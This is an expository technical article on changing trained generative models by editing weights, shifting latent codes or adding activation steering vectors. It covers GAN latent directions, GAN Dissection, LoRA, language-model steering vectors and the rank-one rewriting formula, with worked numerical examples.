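# Editing the weights of a generative model, compared with steering its latent codes or activations

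## The three places where a generative model can be changed

A generative model is a neural network that produces new images or text resembling its training data. People can change a trained model's output without training it again from scratch by changing its input, the numbers it computes from that input (its activations), or its learned parameters (its weights). Researchers have used all three approaches to alter faces and objects in pictures, correct facts in language models, and stop image generators from drawing particular subjects.

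Suppose a model generates pictures of cars and someone wants larger wheels. They might get them by editing the model's weights or by steering its latent codes or activations, but these methods differ in how many cars they change and how long the change lasts.

### One image through a GAN

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the generative adversarial network, or GAN, which consists of two networks with opposed training goals. The generator $G$ turns random numbers $z$ into an image. The discriminator $D$ takes an image $x$ and outputs the probability that it came from the training data. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the pair to counterfeiters and police. Training alternates between the two networks on a shared objective:

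$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

In theory, with enough capacity, adversarial training ends when generated images follow the same distribution as real ones and the discriminator outputs one half for every image. Most editing methods then use only the generator.

The random input $z$ is the latent code, the vector that determines which image comes out. *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018) introduced StyleGAN, in which $z$ has 512 numbers. A small eight-layer network converts $z$ into a second vector of 512 numbers, $w$. The picture starts as a 4×4 grid of learned numbers, identical for every image, and 18 layers build it up to 1024×1024 pixels. Each layer slides small blocks of learned numbers, called convolution kernels, across the previous layer's output, multiplying and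 adding to produce a stack of grids, or channels. StyleGAN then rescales each channel to zero mean and unit variance, multiplies it by one number and adds another, both computed from $w$. So the code acts on every layer, and its effect depends on the layer's depth. When Karras and colleagues swapped the code between two faces at the coarsest layers, the faces exchanged pose, face shape and eyeglasses. Swapping it at the finest layers mostly changed the colours.

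The numbers that a layer computes for this particular car are its activations. Another code gives other activations. The kernels and the rest of the learned parameters are the weights, $\theta$, and they stay the same for every car. StyleGAN has 26.2 million of them. Cherepkov, Voynov and Babenko (2021), in *Navigating the GAN Parameter Space for Semantic Image Editing*, write the finished picture as $G_\theta(z)$, which keeps the two ingredients apart: $z$ picks the car, $\theta$ fixes how codes become cars. (StyleGAN also adds random noise at each layer for details such as the placement of single hairs. With that noise fixed, $z$ and $\theta$ settle the whole image.)

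It is often useful to cut the generator in two at some layer. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Leveraging Pre-trained Generative Adversarial Networks*, do this to explain how researchers study single layers. With $A$ for the layers up to the cut and $B$ for the layers after it,

$$G_\theta(z) = B_\theta(A_\theta(z)),$$

and $A_\theta(z)$ is the set of activations at the cut. In StyleGAN the later layers also receive $w$ directly, which this shorthand leaves out.

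### Diffusion models and language models

GANs have since largely given way to diffusion models for making images from text. As *Diffusion Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets out, a fixed process adds random noise to a training example step by step until only noise is left, and a network learns to reverse the steps. To generate, the network starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, made this cheaper by denoising a compressed version of the image, which a decoder expands into pixels at the end. Stable Diffusion works this way, and *Attend-and-Excite* (2023) describes how a separate text encoder turns its prompt into one vector per token (a word or part of a word). The prompt enters the denoising network through cross-attention. At each location in the image,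 a matrix $W_Q$ turns the current image activations into a query. Matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$ turn each token's vector into an attention key and an attention value. The better a token's key matches the query, the more of its value the layer passes to that location:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where $d$ is the length of a query or key. With "a car with large wheels" as the prompt, the value for "wheels" should go mainly to the places where wheels are forming. Current diffusion models still rely heavily on this mechanism, according to *Divide-and-Denoise* (2026).

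A transformer language model reads a sequence of tokens and predicts the next one. It keeps one vector for each token position, and every layer computes something from these vectors and adds the result back to them. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Each layer has two parts, attention and an MLP. Attention moves information between positions, so the vector at "its" can pick up information from "car" earlier in the sentence. The MLP, a small two-step network, then works on each position separately. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) counts four weight matrices in the attention part (query, key, value and output) and two in the MLP. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into probabilities for the next token.

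The same division into input, activations and weights applies to all of these models, though the input looks rather different in each.

| | GAN | Text-to-image diffusion model | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | latent code $z$ (or $w$) | starting noise and prompt | prompt |
| Activations | channels at each layer | channels and attention maps, new at every denoising step | residual stream and layer outputs at every token |
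| Weights | mainly convolution kernels | convolution and attention matrices, reused at every step | attention and MLP matrices, reused at every token |

### Three ways to get larger wheels

Latent steering adds a shift $h$ to the latent code $z$, replacing $G_\theta(z)$ with $G_\theta(z+h)$, and leaves the weights $\theta$ unchanged. The edit affects only the images whose codes are shifted, and returning to the original $z$ undoes it. The generator can still output only images that some code already produces, so if no code yields a car with wheels as large as desired, no choice of $h$ will produce one.

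Activation steering leaves the latent code $z$ unchanged and adds $v$ to the activations partway through the run, giving $B_\theta(A_\theta(z)+v)$, where $A_\theta$ is the first layers and $B_\theta$ is the remaining ones. It can also overwrite activations. Liu and colleagues describe experiments that set selected channels to zero or to a constant. Because activations in an image generator have positions, the change can be limited to one area of the image, such as the area around a front wheel. The change lasts for one run. If the same $v$ is added for every input, it is a steering vector, the form most familiar from language models.

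A weight edit adds a shift $\xi$ to the weights $\theta$ and leaves the code $z$ unchanged, so the output becomes $G_{\theta+\xi}(z)$. The shift has one entry for each weight, though most entries may be zero, as when the edit changes a single layer. Cherepkov and colleagues found a $\xi$ that changes wheel size in a StyleGAN2 trained on cars. Varying a multiplier $t$ on $\xi$ makes the wheels gradually larger or smaller. The edit applies to every code, including codes for cars that nobody meant to alter, and remains in the saved model until someone removes it.

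*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares the corresponding methods in language models. It recommends changing weights when the new behaviour should be global and persistent, and changing activations when it should be local, conditional or temporary. This is sensible advice, but it describes typical use more than any hard limit. If an operator adds the same steering vector on every run, users see a permanent change. The paper also rates fine-tuning (further training on new examples) as hard to reverse. That is true if the model's owner kept no record of the change, but anyone who saved $\xi$ can subtract it. The deeper difference is that the effect of a weight change depends on what enters the altered layer, while a steering vector is the same for every input.

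### LoRA

Not every useful weight change comes from editing in the narrow sense. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a form of fine-tuning, and it matters because its result is a small, separate weight change that someone can store, add and take away. Take a weight matrix $W_0$ that turns an input $x$ into $W_0x$. Ordinary fine-tuning may alter every entry of it. Hu and colleagues freeze $W_0$ and train two thin matrices beside it:

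$$W_0x + BAx$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are matrices, not the halves of a generator. If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, with $r$ far smaller than $d$ or $k$. The product $BA$ has rank at most $r$, which means it is a sum of at most $r$ pieces, each a column vector times a row vector. When $r$ is 1, the change is a rank-one update. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from the original model. *BaLoRA* (2026) gives the same method.

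A low-rank change to a weight matrix takes far less storage than a full one. One attention matrix in GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, has 12,288 rows and 12,288 columns, or about 151 million entries. A rank-one change to it needs only 24,576 numbers. Hu and colleagues reported that a rank of one or two could be enough to adapt a model of this size. When they changed only the query and value matrices, at rank 4, the file stored for each task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

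After training, $BA$ can be added to the weights, giving $W = W_0 + BA$, and subtracting it restores the original weights. Hu and colleagues note that it can also stay separate, so that one running model can apply different additions to different requests. In that case the saved weights never change, and the model adds $BAx$ to a layer's output as it runs. The output is the same either way, so the distinction between editing weights and steering activations is not sharp.

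### Measuring what an edit did to an image

Experiments on image generators need to know how far an edit changed a picture and whether the results still look real. Comparing pixels is a poor way to do the first. Blurring a photograph changes it a good deal to the eye while moving each pixel value only slightly, as Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, point out. Their alternative, LPIPS, passes both images through a network trained for another task, typically recognising objects, and compares the activations:

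$$d(x,x') = \sum_l \frac{1}{P_l}\sum_{p} \left\lVert a_l \odot (\hat{y}^{\,l}_{p} - \hat{y}'^{\,l}_{p}) \right\rVert_2^2$$

Here $\hat{y}^{\,l}_{p}$ is the vector of activations at position $p$ of layer $l$, scaled to unit length, and $P_l$ is the number of positions in that layer. The factors $a_l$ weight the channels, and Zhang and colleagues fitted them to human judgments about which of two distorted patches looked closer to an original. Even without that fitting, three standard networks scored between 67.0% and 68.9% for agreement with people, against 63.2% for pixel distance. People scored 73.9%, since they often disagree with each other. The patches were only 64 by 64 pixels, to keep attention on low-level appearance. LPIPS between $G_\theta(z)$ and $G_{\theta+\xi}(z)$ is therefore a fair guide to how much an edited car changed, but it does not show whether the edit enlarged the wheels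 or changed the paint.

Realism calls for a comparison between whole sets of images. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, proposed the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. They ran 50,000 generated images and a set of real ones through Inception-v3, an image classifier, and recorded the activations of a late layer. FID compares the mean $m$ and covariance $C$ of the generated set with the mean $m_r$ and covariance $C_r$ of the real set:

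$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert m - m_r\rVert_2^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(C + C_r - 2(CC_r)^{1/2}\right)$$

A lower FID is better, and the changes that led to StyleGAN reduced it from 8.04 to 4.40 on a set of face photographs. Heusel and colleagues checked that FID rises steadily as they add noise, blur or black rectangles to images. It assumes that the activations follow a Gaussian distribution, but Liu and colleagues caution that they do not always do so.

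FID can be misleading as a measure of editing. A generator keeps its good score if the edit has no effect. An edit that gives every car large wheels can worsen FID even if each picture is convincing, because real cars have wheels of many sizes.

### Two questions about the same wheels

Changing a generative model's weights, latent code or activations can enlarge a wheel, but the three interventions may not be equivalent. For a single car, an activation edit can reproduce a weight edit by recording the altered layer's output in the edited model and pasting it into a run of the original. Finding one fixed activation shift that works for every car is harder. Reproducing a weight edit through latent steering is more demanding still, because it requires an $h$ for which $G_\theta(z+h) = G_{\theta+\xi}(z)$. A latent code has only 512 numbers, while the model has millions of weights, so latent steering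 plausibly can't reproduce some edits, though this difference in size doesn't prove that it fails for any particular one.

The other question is whether a successful edit shows where the model stores a concept. The search for such places is called localization. Suppose that $\xi$ changes only the fifth layer and the wheels grow. The generator does not necessarily store wheel size in that layer, which may only pass along what earlier layers computed, and an edit to the seventh might have worked just as well. This matters when the aim is to remove a concept. Changing the weights at the edited layer might remove the concept if it is stored there, but otherwise the model may still hold it and produce it again from a different prompt.

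## Steering through latent codes and through activations

Comparing a weight edit with a latent shift $h$ or an activation shift $v$ first requires finding an $h$ or $v$ that produces the desired change. Moving a latent code in a random direction rarely works. In *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space* (Voynov and Babenko, 2020), doing this with a generator of handwritten digits usually changed several features of the digit at once. Around 2020, researchers developed several ways to find directions that change one recognisable feature, such as a smile, and leave most of the picture unchanged.

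### Directions from labels

Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *InterFaceGAN*, assumed that a yes-or-no attribute such as smiling splits the latent space in two along a flat boundary, or hyperplane. They generated 500,000 faces from random codes, and a classifier trained on labelled photographs scored each face for smiling. Because the classifier made mistakes on ambiguous faces, they kept only the 10,000 codes with the highest scores and the 10,000 with the lowest. On 70% of these they trained a linear support vector machine, which finds the flat boundary that separates two groups of points by the widest margin. The smile direction is the boundary's normal, the unit vector $n$ perpendicular to it, and the edit is

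$$z' = z + \alpha n.$$

A positive $\alpha$ adds a smile and a negative one removes it. Shen and colleagues found boundaries for pose, smile, age, gender and eyeglasses in Progressive GAN, a forerunner of StyleGAN. Each boundary correctly classified over 95% of the held-out clear cases and over 75% of the faces left out of the selection.

Each entry of $z$ is drawn from a standard normal distribution, so the signed distance $n^\top z$ from a boundary through the origin also follows one. About two thirds of random codes lie within 1 of the boundary, and fewer than one in a million lie more than 5 away. A large strength $\alpha$ therefore gives the generator a code unlike nearly all those it received in training. Shen and colleagues saw good edits near the boundary, but faces they pushed far from it stopped looking like the same person. *High Resolution Face Editing with Masked GAN Latent Code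 Optimization* (2021) describes the same trade-off in StyleGAN2, where small steps barely changed the attribute and large ones tended to change the person's identity.

Even moderate edits had side effects. Making a face older also tended to make it male, since age and gender went together in the training photographs. Shen and colleagues corrected for this by removing from the age direction $n_1$ whatever part of it pointed along the gender direction $n_2$:

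$$n_1 - (n_1^\top n_2)\,n_2$$

With $n_1 = (0.8, 0.6)$ and $n_2 = (0, 1)$, the corrected direction is $(0.8, 0)$, and moving along it does not change the second coordinate. This correction works only for side effects that someone has thought of and labelled.

### The spaces Z, W and W+

Part of the trouble is that the random codes $z$, which make up the space Z, have a distribution that is fixed in advance. Karras and colleagues gave the example of training photographs that include no long-haired men. Every region of Z must still produce a plausible face, so the mapping from codes to images bends to exclude the missing combination, and a straight step in Z then changes several features at once. The space W contains the vectors $w$ that StyleGAN's mapping network computes from $z$. Its distribution is not fixed, so training can undo much of the bending.

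Shen and colleagues' results agree with this account. In Z, a long step along the pose direction could alter skin colour, whereas edits in W worked better. The attribute directions in W were also almost perpendicular, so correcting for side effects changed almost nothing. Yet ageing a face in W could still add glasses, which shows that perpendicular directions do not guarantee separate effects in the picture.

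StyleGAN normally sends the same $w$ to all 18 layers. In *Image2StyleGAN*, Abdal, Qin and Wonka (2019) gave each layer its own vector, for a total of $18 \times 512 = 9{,}216$ numbers, and called the larger space W+. To edit a real photograph, they first needed a code that reproduces it, so they started from some code and adjusted it by gradient descent until the generated image matched. The search gave poor results in W but succeeded in W+, where a generator trained only on human faces could even reproduce cats and cars. When they blended the codes of two such unrelated images, the contours of a human face appeared halfway, so they conjectured that the early layers still build a face and the later ones paint over it.

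Whether latent steering can reach a given image therefore depends on which latent space is used. Images from the wider space, W+, can be harder to edit. In *Designing an Encoder for StyleGAN Image Manipulation*, Tov, Alaluf and colleagues (2021) took cars generated from W, found W+ codes that gave nearly identical pictures, and applied the same edits to both. The cars edited from W+ came out warped, probably because the generator was not trained on such codes. Karras and colleagues had mixed at most two codes in one training image, and when they later mixed four, FID rose from 4.40 to 9.03. Tov and colleagues addressed the warping by training an encoder, a network that computes a code directly from a photograph, to output one $w$ plus small offsets for the layers. It reproduced photographs a little less accurately but made them easier to edit.

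The name W+ is ambiguous. Some papers use it only for codes in which every layer's vector could have come from the mapping network, while others allow any vectors.

### Directions without labels

A classifier can find only the attributes that somebody chose to label. Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020), in *GANSpace*, instead looked at how the codes themselves vary. They drew many random $z$, computed each $w$, and applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the points spread most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining spread, and so on. With these directions as the columns of a matrix $V$, an edit is

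$$w' = w + Vx,$$

where each entry of $x$ works like a slider that starts at zero. The user supplies no labels but has to move the sliders, look at the pictures and name what changes.

In a StyleGAN2 trained on faces, the largest component changed apparent gender, and the second changed both apparent gender and head rotation. Applying the second component only to the first three layers, which is an edit in W+, rotated the head with less change in gender. Large changes of layout and viewpoint appeared only in the first 20 or so of the 512 components.

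Many directions still reflected patterns in the training photographs. Making a car sportier also moved it onto an open road, perhaps because advertisers photograph sports cars there. A wrinkles direction aged adults but barely changed a child's face, so the same shift can work for one code and fail for another. Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan (2023), in *Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization*, confirmed that GANSpace edits could be highly entangled. They got less entangled edits with independent component analysis, which finds statistically independent factors rather than the directions of greatest variance.

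BigGAN, which generates many kinds of object, has no W space. According to *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025), Härkönen and colleagues applied the analysis to its activations at an early layer, then used linear regression to find matching directions in Z for editing the latent code.

Voynov and Babenko trained their directions. They put $K$ candidates in the columns of a matrix and, at each training step, picked a random code, a direction $k$ and a step $\varepsilon$ between $-6$ and $6$. The frozen generator produced one image from the original code and one from the shifted code. A second network, the reconstructor, received both images and predicted which direction and what step had produced the difference. Training adjusted the directions and the reconstructor together to reduce

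$$L_{\text{class}}(k, \hat{k}) + \lambda\, L_{\text{step}}(\varepsilon, \hat{\varepsilon}),$$

where hats mark the predictions and $\lambda$ was 0.25. If two directions both change colour, the reconstructor confuses them and the loss stays high, so training pushes them towards different effects.

This objective has a degenerate solution, in which a very long shift makes the generator produce almost the same image whatever the starting code. The reconstructor can easily recognise such a shift, but it is useless for editing. Voynov and Babenko therefore fixed every direction's length at one. They found some edits that few people would have thought to label, including one in BigGAN that whitened the background and left the object intact.

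Eleven people with a background in machine learning judged whether each direction had a single, consistent, understandable effect. For BigGAN, 69% of the judgments of the trained directions were favourable, compared with 66% for changing one entry of the code at a time and 19% for random directions. For Progressive GAN's faces, the trained directions scored 30% and random ones 29%, so people can't necessarily interpret the directions that a network can tell apart.

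### Switching units on and off in an image generator

Shifting a latent code usually affects the whole picture, which makes it a clumsy way to remove one tree. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) worked on activations instead. To measure how well a unit (one channel of a layer) matched an object such as a tree, they enlarged its grid of activations to the size of the image and marked the region where it exceeded a threshold. They compared this region with the one that a segmentation network, which labels each pixel with an object, had marked as tree. The score was the area the two regions shared divided by the total area they covered. If the unit marks 40 pixels, the tree covers 60 and they share 25, the score is $25/75$, or about 0.33. One unit in a generator of dining rooms scored 0.34 for tables, and it matched tables of many colours, materials and shapes.

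A unit might match trees without producing them. To find out, Bau and colleagues overwrote the activations $r$ of a set of units $U$ at positions $P$ and let the remaining layers run as usual:

$$r_{U,P} = 0 \quad\text{(off)} \qquad\text{or}\qquad r_{U,P} = k \quad\text{(on)},$$

with a constant $k$ for each kind of object. They searched for the units that made the largest average difference to the number of tree pixels between on and off. Switching off more of those units removed more trees and left the buildings standing.

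The generator's remaining layers limited the effect of switching units on or off. In conference rooms, switching off 20 of a layer's 512 units erased most people, curtains or windows, but switching off the same number only made tables and chairs smaller and sparser. Bau and colleagues suggested that the generator had learned to treat chairs as essential to a conference room. In some other scenes, similar objects such as paintings replaced the windows. Switching on door units in pictures of churches added doors to buildings, in a size and style that suited each one, but never to the sky or to trees. Later layers can suppress an activation that was raised at an earlier layer.

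### Steering vectors in language models

A language model has no random latent code to shift, so people steer its activations. Ostermann and colleagues trace the usual method to comparisons between two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", which later work replaced with averages over many examples. Let $h_\ell(x)$ be the activation of layer $\ell$ on a text $x$, averaged over its tokens. With $n_+$ texts that show a trait and $n_-$ texts that do not, the steering vector is

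$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{n_+}\sum_{i} h_\ell(x_i^+) \;-\; \frac{1}{n_-}\sum_{j} h_\ell(x_j^-),$$

and steering replaces each activation $h$ at that layer with $h + \alpha v_\ell$.

In a layer with only three numbers, two altruistic answers might give activations $(3,1,0)$ and $(5,1,2)$, with mean $(4,1,1)$, and two selfish answers $(1,1,2)$ and $(1,3,0)$, with mean $(1,2,1)$. The steering vector is the difference between the means, $(3,-1,0)$. Its third entry is zero because the third number varied between answers but had the same average in both groups. If the model later computes $(2,2,1)$ at some token, steering with $\alpha = 0.5$ changes this to $(3.5, 1.5, 1)$, which resembles the altruistic examples. Steering with $\alpha = 2$ gives $(8, 0, 1)$, whose first two numbers are outside the range of the four answers. The later layers then receive activations unlike those in training, and the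 text may become incoherent.

The model itself usually generates the examples. In *Persona Matters* (2026), one system prompt encourages a trait and another encourages its opposite, and a second language model discards answers that score below 50 out of 100 for either the trait or coherence. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), which steers altruism in Qwen 2.5-7B, keeps a pair of answers only if the positive one scores at least 50 for the trait and the negative one scores below 50. The user therefore has to supply instructions, questions and a judge, but no labelled data.

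Activations have no equivalent of the natural scale in Z, so people choose the layer and the strength largely by trial. *Persona Matters* steers about halfway through each model, and *Persona Vectors in Games* concentrates on layer 20. *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) fixes $\alpha$ at 2.0, tries many layers, and picks the one with the strongest trait among those where coherence stays at 50 or above.

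### How well steering vectors work

Ostermann and colleagues report a 2025 comparison in which plain mean differences steered better than sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many features. This makes the simple method a serious option, but its success is hard to predict from the activations alone. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested 50 behaviours and found no meaningful relation between how far apart the positive and negative activations were and how strongly the steered model showed the behaviour.

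*Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) reports that Frising and Balcells found a related gap with personality: linear directions for the Big Five traits detected a trait well but steered it less well. A direction can detect a trait if it separates two sets of activations, but steering also requires the later layers to turn a shift along that direction into the intended text. Later layers may fail to do this, as in the earlier example where doors would not appear in the sky.

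Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan (2026) argue in *Steering by Influence* that the averages are also imperfect, because they pick up unrelated concepts and a few tokens can dominate them. Their method estimates how much each example contributes to the model's representation of a concept and gives the strongest examples more weight. It then fits a map that moves ordinary activations towards the weighted ones. The method outperformed earlier maps of this kind at reducing toxic text, introducing chosen objects and making answers more truthful, and it largely preserved the model's general abilities. The comparison was only with other such maps, so it doesn't show how much the weighting would improve a plain steering vector.

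Combining vectors is also unreliable. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* cites one 2026 result that adding vectors works when they are nearly perpendicular, and another that the directions for the Big Five personality traits depend on one another. InterFaceGAN's results with age and glasses suggest that even perpendicular vectors need testing on outputs.

### A vector that nobody removes

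In ordinary use, each of these methods changes one output at a time.

| Method | What the user supplies | What sets the strength | What one use changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled direction | a classifier or hand labels | $\alpha$ | the image from one code |
| Principal components | time to inspect and name them | the sliders $x$ and the choice of layers | the image from one code |
| Trained directions | a second network to train, then inspection | $\varepsilon$ | the image from one code |
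| GAN Dissection | a segmentation network | the number of units and the constant $k$ | chosen places in one image |
| Steering vector | contrasting examples and usually a judge | $\alpha$ and the layer | the text from one run |

Steering can be built permanently into a model. A company could compute an altruism vector, build its addition into layer 20 and release the result, so that users couldn't switch it off. Bau and colleagues did something similar with images. They spent about ten minutes finding 20 units that caused visible flaws, then switched them off in every picture. On images prone to those flaws, FID fell from 43.16 to 27.14 (lower is better), and they described this as improving the GAN.

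An operator can switch on a LoRA addition for a single request, so how long the change lasts does not determine whether the company has edited the model's weights. Ostermann and colleagues define steering as intervening on activations without updating the parameters, and by that definition the permanent vector is still steering. But the released model now contains a fixed list of numbers that it uses for every input, which is hard to distinguish from a weight. Adding the list is the same as changing a bias, a constant that a layer adds to its output.

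We can therefore reasonably call the permanent vector a weight edit, but a very limited one. With $v = (3,-1,0)$ and $\alpha = 1$, the model adds exactly $(3,-1,0)$ at layer 20 for both a question about charity and a question about sorting a list, whether or not altruism is relevant. A change $\xi$ to a weight matrix adds $\xi x$ instead, so an editor can choose $\xi$ to make the addition large for one kind of input $x$ and close to zero for the rest.

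## Solving for a weight change that carries out a chosen edit

A generator trained on photographs of churches usually puts pointed roofs on towers. Replacing those roofs with treetops on every tower the model draws from then on requires a weight change that affects the tops of towers and little else. David Bau, the first author of *GAN Dissection*, began looking for such changes after failing to add doors to the sky in generated images. According to MIT News' *Rewriting the rules of machine-generated art*, the failure suggested to him that the network contained something like a program's "if" statement, which someone might be able to find and rewrite.

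*Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (Bau, Liu and colleagues, 2020) derives a formula for the weight change. The formula needs no new training photographs, and a single example of the new behaviour can be enough.

### Why tuning all the weights overfits

The obvious approach is to pick a handful of latent codes $z_i$, edit each generated picture by hand to get a target $x_{*i}$, and search for weights that reproduce the targets while keeping other pictures the same:

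$$\theta_1 = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_z\big[\ell(G_{\theta_0}(z),\, G_\theta(z))\big] + \lambda \sum_i \ell(x_{*i},\, G_\theta(z_i))$$

Here $\theta_0$ are the original weights, $\ell$ is a perceptual distance such as LPIPS, and $\lambda$ sets how much the edited examples count relative to everything else.

Five edited churches are too few to determine StyleGAN2's weights, which number about 30 million. Many settings of the weights put treetops on those five towers, including some that rely on accidental details of the five pictures and leave every other tower with its roof. Bau and colleagues found that this kind of tuning quickly overfits the examples in this way. The first term of the objective doesn't prevent the overfitting and can make it worse, because it averages over all codes, including those that produce other towers, and so penalises the generalisation that the editor wants.

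They therefore changed the weights of only one layer, and they compared that layer's outputs instead of finished pictures. Let $k$ be the vector that enters the layer at one location, $f(k;W)$ the layer's output, and $v_{*i}$ the output that would produce the desired edit. The objective becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_k\big[\lVert f(k;W_0) - f(k;W)\rVert^2\big] + \lambda \sum_i \lVert v_{*i} - f(k_{*i};W)\rVert^2.$$

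One layer can still contain more than a million weights, far too many for a few examples to determine. To narrow the choice further, Bau and colleagues treated the layer as a memory.

### A layer as a linear associative memory

In this view the vector $k$ is a key, and the layer looks up a value $v$ for it. (These are not the keys and values of attention.) Take a layer with 512 input channels, 256 output channels and kernels that cover 3×3 locations. The key at one location has 512 numbers. Through the kernels it affects a 3×3 patch of the output, so its value has $256 \times 9 = 2{,}304$ numbers. Arranging the kernels as a matrix $W$ with 2,304 rows and 512 columns gives

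$$v = Wk,$$

and the layer adds up the overlapping patches from neighbouring locations. The rearrangement leaves the computation as it was.

Bau and colleagues found some visual support for the idea. When they searched many generated images of churches for locations whose keys closely matched a given key, they tended to find similar parts of the scene. Rendering a single value, with the activations everywhere else set to zero, produced a small recognisable shape.

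A matrix can store pairs of keys and values exactly if the keys all have length one and are perpendicular to each other. The matrix is then $W = \sum_i v_i k_i^\top$. Multiplying it by $k_j$ gives $v_j$, because $k_i^\top k_j$ is zero for every other key. But a space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 such keys. Teuvo Kohonen and James Anderson, who described these memories independently in the 1970s, also gave Bau and colleagues the way round this limit: allow the keys to overlap, and accept the matrix with the smallest total squared error. With the keys as the columns of $K$ and the values as the columns of $V$,

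$$W_0 = \arg\min_W \lVert V - WK\rVert^2, \qquad\text{which implies}\qquad W_0KK^\top = VK^\top.$$

The hypothesis behind the method is that training leaves each layer close to such an optimum.

### Deriving the rank-one update

Suppose the key $k_*$ stands for the top of a tower and the editor wants it to return a new value $v_*$. The new matrix should do this exactly and otherwise keep the error on the stored pairs as small as possible:

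$$W_1 = \arg\min_W \lVert V - WK\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad W_1k_* = v_*.$$

Lagrange's method for constrained problems adds one term to the earlier equation, an unknown column vector $\Lambda$ times the row $k_*^\top$:

$$W_1KK^\top = VK^\top + \Lambda k_*^\top.$$

The original weights satisfy $W_0KK^\top = VK^\top$, so $W_0KK^\top$ can replace $VK^\top$. Writing $C = KK^\top$ and multiplying by $C^{-1}$ on the right gives

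$$W_1 = W_0 + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top.$$

The change is one column times one row, a rank-one update. The condition $W_1k_* = v_*$ fixes the column, which *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) writes out for the language-model editors that later adopted the formula:

$$\Lambda = \frac{v_* - W_0k_*}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}.$$

The stored values $V$ no longer appear in the solution, so an editor needs to know only which keys usually enter the layer, not what the layer learned to output. Running the generator on random codes supplies those keys. The row direction $C^{-1}k_*$ does not depend on the new value either. In the talk *Rewriting Generative Networks*, Bau (2020) described the direction as the rule and the copied example as the goal. The same direction should therefore work whether the editor wants to put treetops or domes on the towers.

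We can derive the same formula, $W = W_0 + \Lambda(C^{-1}k_*)^\top$, without assuming that the trained layer is an optimal memory. It is also the solution when we minimise the change in the layer's outputs over the sampled keys, $\lVert (W - W_0)K\rVert^2$, subject to $Wk_* = v_*$. The edit could therefore work well even if the memory hypothesis were wrong, which matters for any claim about where the model stores a concept.

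### A worked example with three keys

Let the keys be $(1,0)$, $(1,1)$ and $(0,1)$, and let the first be the one to edit, $k_* = (1,0)$. Summing $kk^\top$ over the three keys gives

$$C = \begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad C^{-1} = \frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad C^{-1}k_* = \left(\tfrac{2}{3}, -\tfrac{1}{3}\right).$$

Dividing the direction by $\tfrac{2}{3}$ gives $(1, -\tfrac12)$, which acts on $k_*$ with strength 1. A simpler choice, $k_*$ itself, $(1,0)$, also acts on $k_*$ with strength 1, but the two directions affect the other two keys differently.

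| Key | Direction $(1,0)$ | Direction $(1,-\tfrac12)$ |
|---|---|---|
| $(1,0)$, to be edited | 1 | 1 |
| $(1,1)$ | 1 | 1/2 |
| $(0,1)$ | 0 | −1/2 |
| Total squared disturbance of the last two | 1 | 0.5 |

If the edit has to add $(4,2)$ to the value of $k_*$, the simple direction also adds $(4,2)$ to the value of $(1,1)$. The direction from the formula adds $(2,1)$ there and subtracts $(2,1)$ from the value of $(0,1)$. This disturbs both values but halves the total squared disturbance, and no other direction gives a smaller total for these three keys.

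The direction also depends on how often each key appears in the sample. If $(1,1)$ appeared ten times, the direction would become $(1, -\tfrac{10}{11})$. It would disturb $(1,1)$ by only $\tfrac{1}{11}$ but $(0,1)$ by $-\tfrac{10}{11}$, so a rare key gets little protection. *Moir* (2026) makes the same point about editing language models, where the text chosen for collecting the sample keys determines what the edit preserves. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) argues that in such models the correction by $C^{-1}$ can be redundant and may distort the model over many edits.

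The formula also needs an invertible $C$, so the sampled keys have to vary in every direction. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* that if part of $k_*$ lies outside the span of the sampled keys, $C$ contains no information about that part, and the update can damage existing associations. In a purely linear layer, an update that acts only along that part would leave the outputs for every sampled key unchanged, though it might still change the outputs for keys that the sample missed.

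### Nonlinear layers and objects larger than one location

A real layer does more than multiply by $W$. It adds biases, rescales channels according to the latent code, and applies a nonlinear function, and no formula then gives $\Lambda$. Bau and colleagues kept the direction $d = C^{-1}k_*$, which depends only on what enters the layer, and found the column by gradient descent:

$$\Lambda_1 = \arg\min_\Lambda \lVert v_* - f(k_*;\, W_0 + \Lambda d^\top)\rVert.$$

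This leaves 2,304 numbers to find in the example layer, in place of 1.2 million.

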